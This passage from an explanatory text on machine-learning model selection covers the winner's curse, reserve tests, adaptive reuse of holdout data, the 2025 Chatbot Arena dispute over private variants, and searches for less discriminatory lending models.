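Published results often include both averages and worst cases, and the two can favour different methods. In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) combined several training methods with their own technique, which replaces the less relevant parts of a training image with parts of another. With this addition, Group DRO had a higher average accuracy across groups than DFR (81.4% against 78.4%) but a lower worst-group accuracy (68.0% against 69.6%). A third method, IRM, did better than both on each measure with the same addition (82.0% and 72.7%), so a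 developer choosing among these three combinations would not have to trade average accuracy against worst-group accuracy.

Choosing by a special test doesn't always help. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models and tested them on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a small blue cube when the training data had included small cubes and blue objects but no small blue cubes. They tried selection rules designed for this shift, but none did better than ordinary validation, even though almost every model had near-perfect ordinary accuracy and ordinary validation could therefore barely distinguish them.

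This may be because, in the worst-group experiments, Idrissi and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on the same kinds of groups they later used to judge them, whereas new combinations of attributes are by definition absent from the training data. This fits the finding of *Don't stop me now* (2026) that no validation measure is best everywhere, but that choosing checkpoints by the measure that ultimately matters generally works well. For a developer who knows which camera a clinic will use, that means testing on images from that camera.

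## Why the best score among many candidates is too high: the winner's curse

Even if a developer tests the candidates on images from the clinic's own camera, the winner's score will usually be too high. A candidate comes first partly because it is good and partly because the test happens to contain images that suit it. New images from the same camera won't favor it in the same way, so it will usually score lower on them. This effect, called the winner's curse, distorts the developer's estimate of how good the chosen model is much more than it distorts which model gets chosen.

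The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield, argued that companies earned poor returns on offshore leases because the highest bidder was often the one that had most overestimated the oil. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that the same problem arises when one person chooses among projects. In their example, three projects are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who picks that project will, on average, get 0.85 less than estimated.

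### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose the true qualities of N candidates follow a bell curve with spread τ, and the test adds independent noise σ to each. The measured scores then also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation √(τ² + σ²). How far the top score lies above the average depends on c(N), the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It is about 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate is therefore

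$$L_{\text{measured}} = c(N)\,\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

On average, only the reliable share of a measured lead, r = τ²/(τ² + σ²), is real. That holds at every score, including the winner's, so the expected true lead is

$$L_{\text{true}} = r\,L_{\text{measured}} = c(N)\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The difference between the two is the inflation:

$$L_{\text{measured}} - L_{\text{true}} = c(N)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

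With 50 candidates and τ and σ both equal to 1 point, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is 2.25 × 1.41, or about 3.2 points. Half of that, 1.6 points, is real. If the average candidate's true accuracy is 70%, the winner will score about 73.2% on the test but get only about 71.6% of new items right.

Under these assumptions, choosing the top scorer still helps on average, even though its score is too high. It has the highest expected quality of all the candidates, and it is expected to be better than the average candidate whenever the candidates really differ. In the example, the winner would be worse than the average candidate only about 2% of the time. A noiseless test would find a candidate 2.25 points above average, and the noisy test still achieves about 70% of that gain.

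The winner's inflated score does harm when the developer uses it for something other than ranking the candidates. If a hospital requires 73% accuracy, this winner will probably pass, even though its true accuracy is likely below 73%. If the current model's true accuracy is 72%, the winner looks more than a point better, but on average it is slightly worse.

Training more candidates increases the real lead and the inflation in the same proportion. In the example, increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 50 raises both from 1.1 to 1.6 points. The share of the observed lead due to luck is 1 − r, however many candidates there are.

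That share varies widely between tests. With the spreads that Jordan measured for ResNet-18 on the standard ImageNet test, the best of 50 runs would appear to lead by 0.27 points, but only about 0.02 points of that lead would be real. On the pixelated images, almost all of the best model's lead would be real.

The winner's curse does not depend on bell curves. Smith and Winkler prove that it follows from unbiased estimates alone. Write qᵢ for candidate i's true quality and sᵢ for its score. Then

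$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i s_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i q_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[q_{\text{winner}}\big]$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the top score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's score, and that score equals the candidate's quality on average. The right-hand inequality holds because the winner can't be better than the best candidate. The top score therefore tends to overstate even the best candidate's quality.

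### When the choice suffers too

The candidate with the highest score may not be the best bet if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a spread of 1 point. Candidate A took a long test with noise of 0.5 points and scored 2 points above average, while candidate B took a short test with noise of 2 points and scored 3 points above average. The reliable share of that lead is 80% for A and 20% for B, so their expected true leads are 1.6 and 0.6 points. The developer should choose A, though B scored a point higher. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, which shrinks noisier estimates further towards the average.

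The candidates should also come from the same procedure, as they do when only the seed changes. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), Cawley and Talbot studied the usual practice of tuning a model's settings to get the best validation score. They adjusted the settings of several classifiers to reduce the cross-validation error, measured by holding out each part of the training data in turn. As the search went on, this error could keep falling while the error on new data began to rise.

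This can't happen in the formulas above, where more candidates always mean a better winner on average. Each new seed is another draw from the same distribution of quality. But a search over settings can move towards models with more inflated validation scores and lower true quality. A developer who re-runs a fixed pipeline is therefore safer than one who tunes many settings against a small stress test.

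Cawley and Talbot also found that reporting the score used for tuning can introduce a bias as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. They conclude that low variance is at least as important in a selection criterion as being unbiased. A stress test achieves low variance mostly by having enough items.

### Large tests, small tests and small groups

D'Amour and colleagues had 50,000 images for each kind of artificial damage in ImageNet-C, but only 287 from the new retinal camera. If exactly one of any two candidates is right on 10% of the images, the item-by-item formula gives noise of 0.1 points on 50,000 images and 1.3 points on 287. The table shows how this noise affects the result of choosing the best of ten candidates with a true spread of 1 point. Its middle row uses 3,712 images, the size of the ordinary test for the eye-disease models.

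| Test images | Noise (points) | Measured lead | True lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 3,712 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 287 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Selecting the best-scoring model on the smallest test produces the largest apparent improvement and the smallest real one. A developer who judged stress tests by apparent improvement would therefore trust the smallest test most, even though it is the least useful for choosing a model.

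D'Amour and colleagues trained ten eye-disease models and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. The scores varied more on images from a new camera than on the ordinary test. To check whether the size of the new test could explain this, they compared the two standard deviations, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and found a p-value of 0.007. But the new test had only 287 images, and the noise in a smaller test would widen the spread even if all ten models were equally good. D'Amour and colleagues do not report subtracting that noise. The calibration differences described earlier are better evidence that the models really behave differently on this camera, but they don't show which of the ten is best.

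Choosing by worst-group accuracy makes the problem worse. In the skin-condition test, skin type III had 2,619 images and type V had 109. With the same 10% rate of disagreement, the noise would be about 0.4 points in the larger group and 2.1 points in the smaller one. If the model is about equally good on both, the smaller group will often have the lowest score because its score varies more. The ranking of candidates would then depend largely on chance differences in their scores on 109 images.

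Taking the lowest of several scores adds noise even when the groups are the same size. Suppose 50 candidates are all truly 80% accurate in each of five groups of 100 images, with independent noise of 2.2 points per group. A typical candidate's lowest score will be about 77.4%, while the best of the 50 lowest scores will be about 80.5%. This apparent gain of 3 points in worst-group accuracy is due entirely to noise, so on a fresh test of the same size the winner's lowest score would average 77.4% again. Choosing by overall accuracy on the same 500 images would give a smaller false gain of about 2.2 points.

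If every candidate does much worse on one group than on the others, its lowest score will always come from that group. Taking the minimum then adds no further noise, but the group may still be too small to rank the candidates reliably. A developer who cares about rare patients therefore has to collect many more images of them than a random sample would contain.

### How many test items are enough

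The formulas above require an estimate of the true spread. A cruder calculation avoids this by asking how large a test must be for every candidate's score to be close to its true accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one candidate's score on n independent items is off by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). For N candidates, the chance that any score is off by more than t is at most N times as large. Setting that limit equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for n gives

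$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

For 50 candidates, an error of at most 2 points and 95% confidence, N is 50, t is 0.02 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6, and dividing by 0.0008 gives about 9,500 items. The winner's score is then at most 2 points too high. Its true accuracy is at most 4 points below the best candidate's, because the winner's score could be 2 points too high and the best candidate's 2 points too low.

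A single model would need about 4,600 items for the same guarantee, and 1,000 candidates would need about 13,200. The number of candidates has little effect because the requirement grows only with its logarithm. Halving the error to 1 point has a much larger effect, raising the requirement for 50 candidates to about 38,000 items. With 287 images and ten candidates, the bound guarantees only that every score is within about 10 points of its true value.

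The bound covers the worst case, so the actual errors are usually smaller. But it requires independent items, and 287 photographs from 150 patients would contain less information than 287 from 287 patients. The candidates must also be fixed before the developer sees any results. If the developer looks at the scores, changes the pipeline and trains another 50, the new candidates depend on the test results, and replacing 50 with 100 in the formula does not correct for that.

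### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025 there was a public dispute about the size of the winner's curse on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks chat models. A user types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into scores, so that a chat model scoring 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

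*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some companies tested many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena before releasing one. The researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had trained them. Based on the replies, Meta had 27 private variants there in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7, and Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

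Models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them, so these counts are approximate. Singh and colleagues also couldn't see the private scores, so their data show extensive private testing but not how Meta chose which model to publish. The paper discloses that most of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Private testing was certainly common, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published under the site's previous name, counts over 300 pre-release tests alongside over 400 public models.

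Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1,200 and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. But the paper's summary of this part gives about 100 points for 10 variants. By the formula for the measured lead, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a total spread of about 27 points, while a gain of 100 points from 10 would require 65.

Much of the 50 points reflects real differences in quality among the simulated variants. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score based on 3,000 votes has noise of about 6.3 points. If the simulated scores had that much noise, only about 3 of the 50 points would be inflation, and the other 47 would be the chosen variant's real advantage over the average one.

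The paper's appendix has the same problem. For 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points, Singh and colleagues put the "bias" at about 56 points. They use √(2 ln N), which is 2.8 for 50 variants, in place of the exact c(N), which is 2.25. With the exact value and 3,000 votes per variant, the measured lead is about 47 points, of which 43 are real. They also prove that the expected maximum of several varying scores is higher than the average score, but that would be true even on a test with no noise.

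Arena's operators objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation confuses real differences between variants with chance errors in their scores, and that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose. In their own simulation, which started from real votes, they submitted identical models many times and estimated the resulting inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

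The two sides' estimates are fairly close for identical variants. Singh and colleagues calculate that testing 50 of them inflates the best score by 17.7 points, and using the exact c(N) would give about 14. Even 18 points would raise a model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 52.6%. But scores on a crowded leaderboard are close together, so a few points can move a model several places.

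Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. With intervals of that width, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company that always published the higher of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average from luck alone.

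They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both been finalists on Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Luck alone would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so some of the gap is probably real. However, Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of what they obtained, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The case resembles the proposal to use stress tests to choose among near-equivalent models, because Cohere's usual tests did not settle which version was better and the extra test probably showed a real difference.

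A leaderboard can be unfair even when the top model's lead is real. A company that tries 27 models can outrank one that tries only one, even if the second company's models are better on average. Selecting the best of many helps someone looking for a good model to use, but it misleads someone who wants to know which company trains better models.

The lead may also be specific to the kind of prompts and votes on Arena. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a test made from Arena prompts, up from 23.5% with no Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that the test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment also trained a model on Arena data rather than choosing among finished models, so it doesn't measure how well a lead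 gained by selection holds outside Arena.

Meta's entry raised a separate problem, because the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the version that Meta had released for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They then added the released version. Users could not have learned how good that version was from the customised model's score, however many votes the score was based on.

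Arena also denied having a secret policy and pointed to rules published in March 2024, which limit the public leaderboard to models that other people can use (LMSYS, 2024). That makes sense for readers choosing a model, but it also keeps the scores of rejected variants off the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private tests, for example to three variants at a time.

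The operators adopted neither proposal. They promised to state explicitly that every company may test multiple variants. They also said that if a company had tested more than ten in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rule covered every model that a company had tested anonymously before release, however many variants it had tried. But the policy requires only "enough fresh votes", without giving a number. Companies may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately.

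Fresh votes reduce the inflation because they were not used to choose the winner, but whether it "quickly goes to zero", as Arena claims, depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose the winner of 50 identical variants has 3,000 votes from before its release and an inflation of 14 points. If the operators add 2,000 fresh votes and calculate the score from all 5,000, about 8 points of inflation will remain. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 39,000 fresh votes. A score calculated only from the 2,000 fresh votes would have no inflation from the selection, but its noise would be about 7.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the original 3,000 votes.

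## Confirming the chosen model on tests that did not choose it

Before deployment, a developer can check the chosen model on a reserve test, which is used for neither training nor selection and serves the same purpose as fresh votes on Arena. The developer splits the stress test at random, ranks the candidates on one part and scores the winner on the other. The second score is an unbiased estimate of how well the winner does on items of that kind, but the split leaves fewer items for choosing the model.

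### What a reserve test costs

Suppose 20 candidates have a true spread of 1 point and the full test has noise of 1 point. If the developer ranks them on the full test, the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is 1.32 points, though it appears to be 2.64. Choosing on half the items doubles the variance of the noise and raises σ to 1.41, so the expected true lead falls to

$$L_{\text{true}} = 1.87 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2}} \approx 1.08$$

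Reserving tests for an unbiased estimate therefore lowers the chosen model's real quality by 0.24 points. Other splits change the tradeoff between the estimate and the model's quality. The last column below gives the noise in the winner's lead on the reserve part if the developer scores all the candidates there once for comparison.

| Share of items used to choose | Expected true lead (points) | Noise in the reserve estimate (points) |
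|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.32 | no estimate |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 1.1 |

Splitting a large test into one part for choosing the model and another for confirming the choice loses very little of the gain from selection. Halving the 50,000 pixelated images would reduce that gain by less than half a percent. All items from one patient should go into the same part, because otherwise a model that happens to suit that patient would score better on both.

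With the even split, the winner would score below the average candidate on the reserve half about a quarter of the time, though it would truly be below average only about a tenth of the time. If the developer responds to a low score by promoting the runner-up, the reserve half has helped to make the choice, and the runner-up's score on it is no longer unbiased. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends that people who run a series of benchmark contests keep several test sets and use each one as a validation set after its round. A developer who follows this advice would have to collect new items for every round of selection.

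### Correcting the score without new items

Shrinkage needs no reserve items. The developer multiplies the winner's measured lead by the reliable share r. In the example, r is 0.5, so the lead shrinks from 2.64 points to 1.32.

This correction assumes that the candidates' true scores follow a bell curve. Suppose 19 candidates are identical and one is truly 4.5 points better, perhaps because it alone learned a better strategy. The true spread is again about 1 point, so r is still 0.5. The good candidate's true lead over the average is about 4.3 points, but the estimate after shrinkage would be only 2.1. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, found a related problem in simulations based on data about economic mobility in American neighbourhoods. Shrinkage reduced but did not eliminate the bias in the estimates for the top-ranked neighbourhoods.

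A developer may also want a range instead of a single number. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96σ, but *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the winner's curse makes it unreliable for a winner. With 20 identical candidates and independent noise, the interval would contain the winner's true accuracy only 60% of the time, and with 50 candidates, only 28%.

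Andrews and colleagues correct for this by asking which true accuracies are compatible with the winner's score, given that it had to beat the runner-up's. Suppose the runner-up scored 80 and the noise is 1 point. The winner's score then follows a bell curve with everything below 80 cut off. If the winner scores 83, the cut hardly matters, and the corrected estimate is still almost exactly 83. But if the winner scores 80.1, the corrected estimate drops to about 73, because a much weaker candidate that won by a fluke would usually win narrowly. The corrected interval can also be extremely wide after a narrow win, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that it can even be infinite. This is a serious drawback here, because near-equivalent candidates will often have close scores.

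A projection interval avoids the problem because it is wide enough to cover all the candidates' true accuracies at once. For 20 candidates with independent noise, it is the score plus or minus about 3σ, which is roughly 50% wider than the usual interval. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid, which applies the first correction but only within a slightly wider projection interval. In their simulations with 10 and 50 options, the hybrid interval always had a shorter median length than the projection interval.

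The corrections can be large. When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on charitable giving, their estimates for the best-performing treatment fell below the usual confidence interval. They also show that a plain split wastes information, since the items used to choose the winner still provide some evidence about it. But the split needs no assumption about the shape of the noise or of the true spread, and anyone can check it.

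### When earlier results guide the next model

So far we have assumed that the developer trains a fixed list of candidates and scores them all. In adaptive reuse, earlier results on a test influence which models the developer trains or submits next. For example, a developer might see that models trained with low learning rates did well on the stress test, and then train 20 more with low learning rates.

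*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows why this is worse. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, all decided by coin flips, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. A contestant submits 400 random lists of answers. The best will score about 52%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. The contestant then discards every list that scored below 50% and submits the majority vote of the rest. The remaining lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, it would score about 57% but still get only 50% of new labels right.

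If k models are fixed in advance and scored on n test items, the worst error in their scores grows like √(log k / n). If the items are reused adaptively, with earlier scores influencing which models are tested next, the error can grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 models to 10,000 multiplies the first error by about 1.4 and can multiply the second by 10.

This can happen without anyone deliberately attacking the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the labels. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, built a classifier from the 500 strongest, and tested it on the same held-out examples. The classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, although its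 true accuracy was 50%.

### Revealing less with each score

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a rule for releasing scores. The organiser sets a margin, say 1 point, and keeps a record of the best score released so far. If the record is 80 and a new model scores 80.6, the contestant sees 80 again. If the next model scores 81.3, it has beaten the record by more than the margin, so the contestant sees 81, the score rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.

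This works because the record can rise only about 100 times in 1-point steps, no matter how many models the contestant submits. Most submissions get the same uninformative answer, which limits how far the contestant can adapt to the test. Blum and Hardt can therefore count every model that could arise and bound the error for all of them. But the bound is loose. For 50 submissions and 287 images, it would allow errors of around 50 points.

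They also give a version without a fixed margin, which releases a score only if the new model beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the rankings hardly changed. The main drawback for a developer is that the Ladder hides the scores of models that did not set a record, so the developer can't use them to estimate the true spread or to weigh one test against another.

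Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, compares each model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the difference is below a slightly randomized threshold, the analyst gets back the training score and learns only that the two roughly agree. If it is larger, the analyst gets the held-out score with noise added, and a budget falls by one until it runs out and Thresholdout stops answering. The noise hides the influence of any single held-out item, so the analyst can't fit a model to its quirks. In the simulation with meaningless variables, Thresholdout's scores correctly showed that the classifier was close to chance.

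A stress test would exhaust this budget quickly. Almost every candidate does worse on pixelated images than on its training data, so nearly every query would exceed the threshold. Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate need not come from training data, so a developer could split the stress test and compare the two parts instead. Even then, their theorem would require over a million held-out items to guarantee an error of at most 10 points across 50 queries with a budget of one. Their simulation used weaker settings, for which 10,000 items were enough.

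### How much harm reuse has done

These worst cases seem to be rare in practice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), after researchers had reused the old ones for almost a decade. For the new ImageNet set, ImageNet-V2, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and period as the originals and had crowd workers check them in the same way. Jordan later found little extra spread between seeds on ImageNet-V2.

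Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The newest models lost the least, whereas overfitting to the old tests should have made them lose the most, because their designers had seen the most earlier results. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.11 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they chose the photographs that crowd workers had most often matched to the label, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. They can't rule out that reusing the original test lowered every model's true accuracy by about the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

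The order of models was almost the same on the old and new tests, but the ImageNet models' original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%. The order was less stable among models with similar scores. The model ranked first on the old ImageNet test, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Near-equivalent candidates usually differ by less than this 0.4-point gap.

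Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison, because it randomly divides each test into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The private part is in effect a reserve test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In the most popular competition judged by accuracy, which had 35,247 submissions, the two scores matched closely even among the top tenth. In another large competition, the top tenth's public scores were higher than their private scores, but only by about a point.

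Five of the 34 competitions judged by accuracy had much larger gaps. In one, the test items were not split into public and private parts in a properly random way. In another, the roughly 4,000 test items came from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with 90, 100 or 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive reuse.

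The evidence on tuning a model's settings is less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports at least some overtuning in about 40% of the tuning runs it analyses, meaning that the chosen settings looked better in validation than settings tried earlier but did worse on new data.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, reports that its authors were "deeply surprised" by the ImageNet and Kaggle findings. Neither study covers large language models. The simulations in the Arena dispute are more relevant, but they estimate the score inflation from submitting many copies of one model, not from using earlier scores to design the next model.

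One explanation for the small effects is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. When two models fail on the same images, a lucky set of test images raises both scores, so testing the second adds little to the chance of choosing a model that scores best only by luck.

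Mania and colleagues calculate that even without this effect, 50,000 images are enough to measure 257,397 fixed models to within 1 point, with 95% confidence. Under the cruder Hoeffding bound, they would be enough for only about 550. Accounting for similarity between models raises the first figure about fourfold. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are already following something like the Ladder.

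### Small stress tests

These results are little reassurance for a developer with 50 candidates and 287 images. Fifty candidates are far fewer than 35,000 submissions, but the test is also far smaller than the suggested minimum of 10,000. If the 287 labels were coin flips, the majority-vote attack would score about 59% with only 50 random submissions.

Similarity between models may also give less protection on stress tests. Models trained from different seeds mostly agree on ordinary images, but McCoy's BERT models differed widely on the sentences with subject and object swapped. Selection helps most when candidates differ like this, but their scores are then less likely to rise and fall together.

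The safest procedure with a small test is to fix the list of candidates and the selection rule in advance, score each candidate once, and keep some items for a single final check. A rule like the Ladder may be worth the effort for a large test that the developer expects to use for years.

A reserve test can correct only for the chosen model's luck with the items used to select it. If both halves of the test come from the clinic's portable camera, the reserve score estimates how well the model reads images from that camera, but not how well it handles motion blur.

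## Searching for a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy

Some scholars argue that developers of American lending models have a legal duty to choose carefully among near-equivalent candidates. If two models predict repayment equally well but one rejects far more women, a lender would need a good reason to use the one that rejects more. The argument relies on a part of discrimination law that federal agencies have been dismantling since 2025.

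### Disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a policy puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of a lender that judges applicants by gross income, which can disadvantage older people because they pay a smaller share of their income in tax. Adjusting for tax would be a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a policy that serves the same business purpose while disadvantaging the group less.

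National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation* (2026) summarises the legal test that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out in 2013. The person suing must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The lender can then defend it as necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as predicting who will repay. The person suing can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that purpose. According to Gillis and colleagues, courts rarely reach this last step, so there is little case law on what counts as an alternative.

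### Why accuracy alone may not justify a model

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 in each group would repay. Model A wrongly approves 10 men and wrongly rejects 10 women, so it approves 70 men and 50 women. Model B wrongly approves five people and wrongly rejects five in each group, so it approves 60 men and 60 women. Both models are 90% accurate, and each rejects 10 people who would repay and approves 10 who would default. The lender would earn about the same with either, but choosing B over A would remove a 20-point gap in approval rates between men and women.

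Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use the title term for equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or inner workings. They point out that the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed lenders to use a practice with a disparate impact only if it met a business need that they couldn't reasonably meet as well with less disparity. A lender therefore can't defend a model by its accuracy if an equally accurate model with less disparate impact is available. The paper concludes that lenders take a legal risk if they don't adopt the least discriminatory of their equally accurate models.

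Some men would get a loan under model A but not under model B, and they might object that the lender had discriminated against them. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim's reply that nobody is entitled to have a lender use a particular model when another is equally accurate.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should require firms to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. They expect such a model to exist "in nearly all cases" where a model has a disparate impact. But how much the disparity can be reduced, and whether a firm can achieve that reduction by retraining, are empirical questions.

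### What a search of 100 models finds

To search, a lender trains many models, discards those that are not accurate enough, and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups on data kept out of training. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three tolerances that lenders use in practice: performance within one or two percentage points of the current model's, performance within the current model's confidence interval, and performance still better than an earlier system's.

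Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple form of this search without an accuracy threshold. One of their datasets, Adult, contains census records used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 at random, and chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on an evaluation set. They measured that model on a separate test set and repeated the draw 2,000 times.

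The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models searched. Utility rises when a model selects more people who qualify and falls when it selects more who don't.

| Model | What varied | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | Choice also had the smallest gap on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Sample of training data | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Sample of training data | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
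| Random forest | Sample of training data | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| Random forest | Seed only | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant, and the winner's curse does not inflate them because Laufer and colleagues measured them on separate data. The random forests also gained utility, but with logistic regression the search found a model with significantly lower utility, so a real search needs an accuracy threshold.

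Changing only the seed narrowed the gap slightly. If a lender achieved that reduction entirely through extra approvals, it would approve six more people per 1,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, which probably removes most of the variation that a search could use. Single decision trees vary more and gave a larger reduction, but the random forests had higher utility to begin with.

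The search found no significant reduction on the other dataset, German Credit, which has only 1,000 applicants and an already small gap. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the test set 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, while a model picked at random from 100 would have it 1% of the time.

Gillis and colleagues search all linear models of a given form for the one with the smallest gap, rather than relying on random retraining. They consider only models that reject no larger a share of good borrowers than the current model and approve no larger a share of those who would default. These two limits protect profits better than a limit on accuracy, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If a loan of $10,000 earns $1,000 in interest, one default can cost as much as rejecting ten good borrowers.

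Gillis and colleagues report finding less discriminatory models on several consumer-finance tasks. Their method can also prove that no linear model meets these conditions with a smaller gap, which a random search can't do. Such a proof would apply only to linear models and the data they searched, so a neural network might still meet them with a smaller gap.

### D-hacking and hindsight

A lender could make its search look successful by reporting the gap on the data it used to train or choose the model. Black, Gillis and Hall call this kind of manipulation "D-hacking". According to Laufer and colleagues, Black, Gillis and Hall warn in their 2024 paper that reductions in the gap may not persist on new data, and that requiring lenders to report reductions on training data could encourage misleading results.

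Small groups make this easier. If two models disagree on 10% of applicants and the test includes 100 people from the smaller group, chance alone can easily shift the difference between the two models' approval rates for that group by 3 points, five times the reduction Laufer and colleagues got by changing the seed. A regulator could guard against this by asking for the gap measured on a reserve test.

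A court may have no such test. Laufer and colleagues note that by the time of a trial, the person suing may have both the lender's original data and the records of its later applicants. They describe a model that approves exactly the people who repaid in the original data and everyone in the later records. It has perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap on the second, but nobody should use it. The accuracy of a more sensible proposal would also be hard to check on the later records, because repayment can take years and the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

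Laufer and colleagues propose that a model should count as a less discriminatory alternative only if a court can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap between groups. If both models are of the same type, the court can compare their scores on representative data. The court would have more reason to doubt a complex neural network offered in place of a simple formula, because the network may have fitted quirks of the data.

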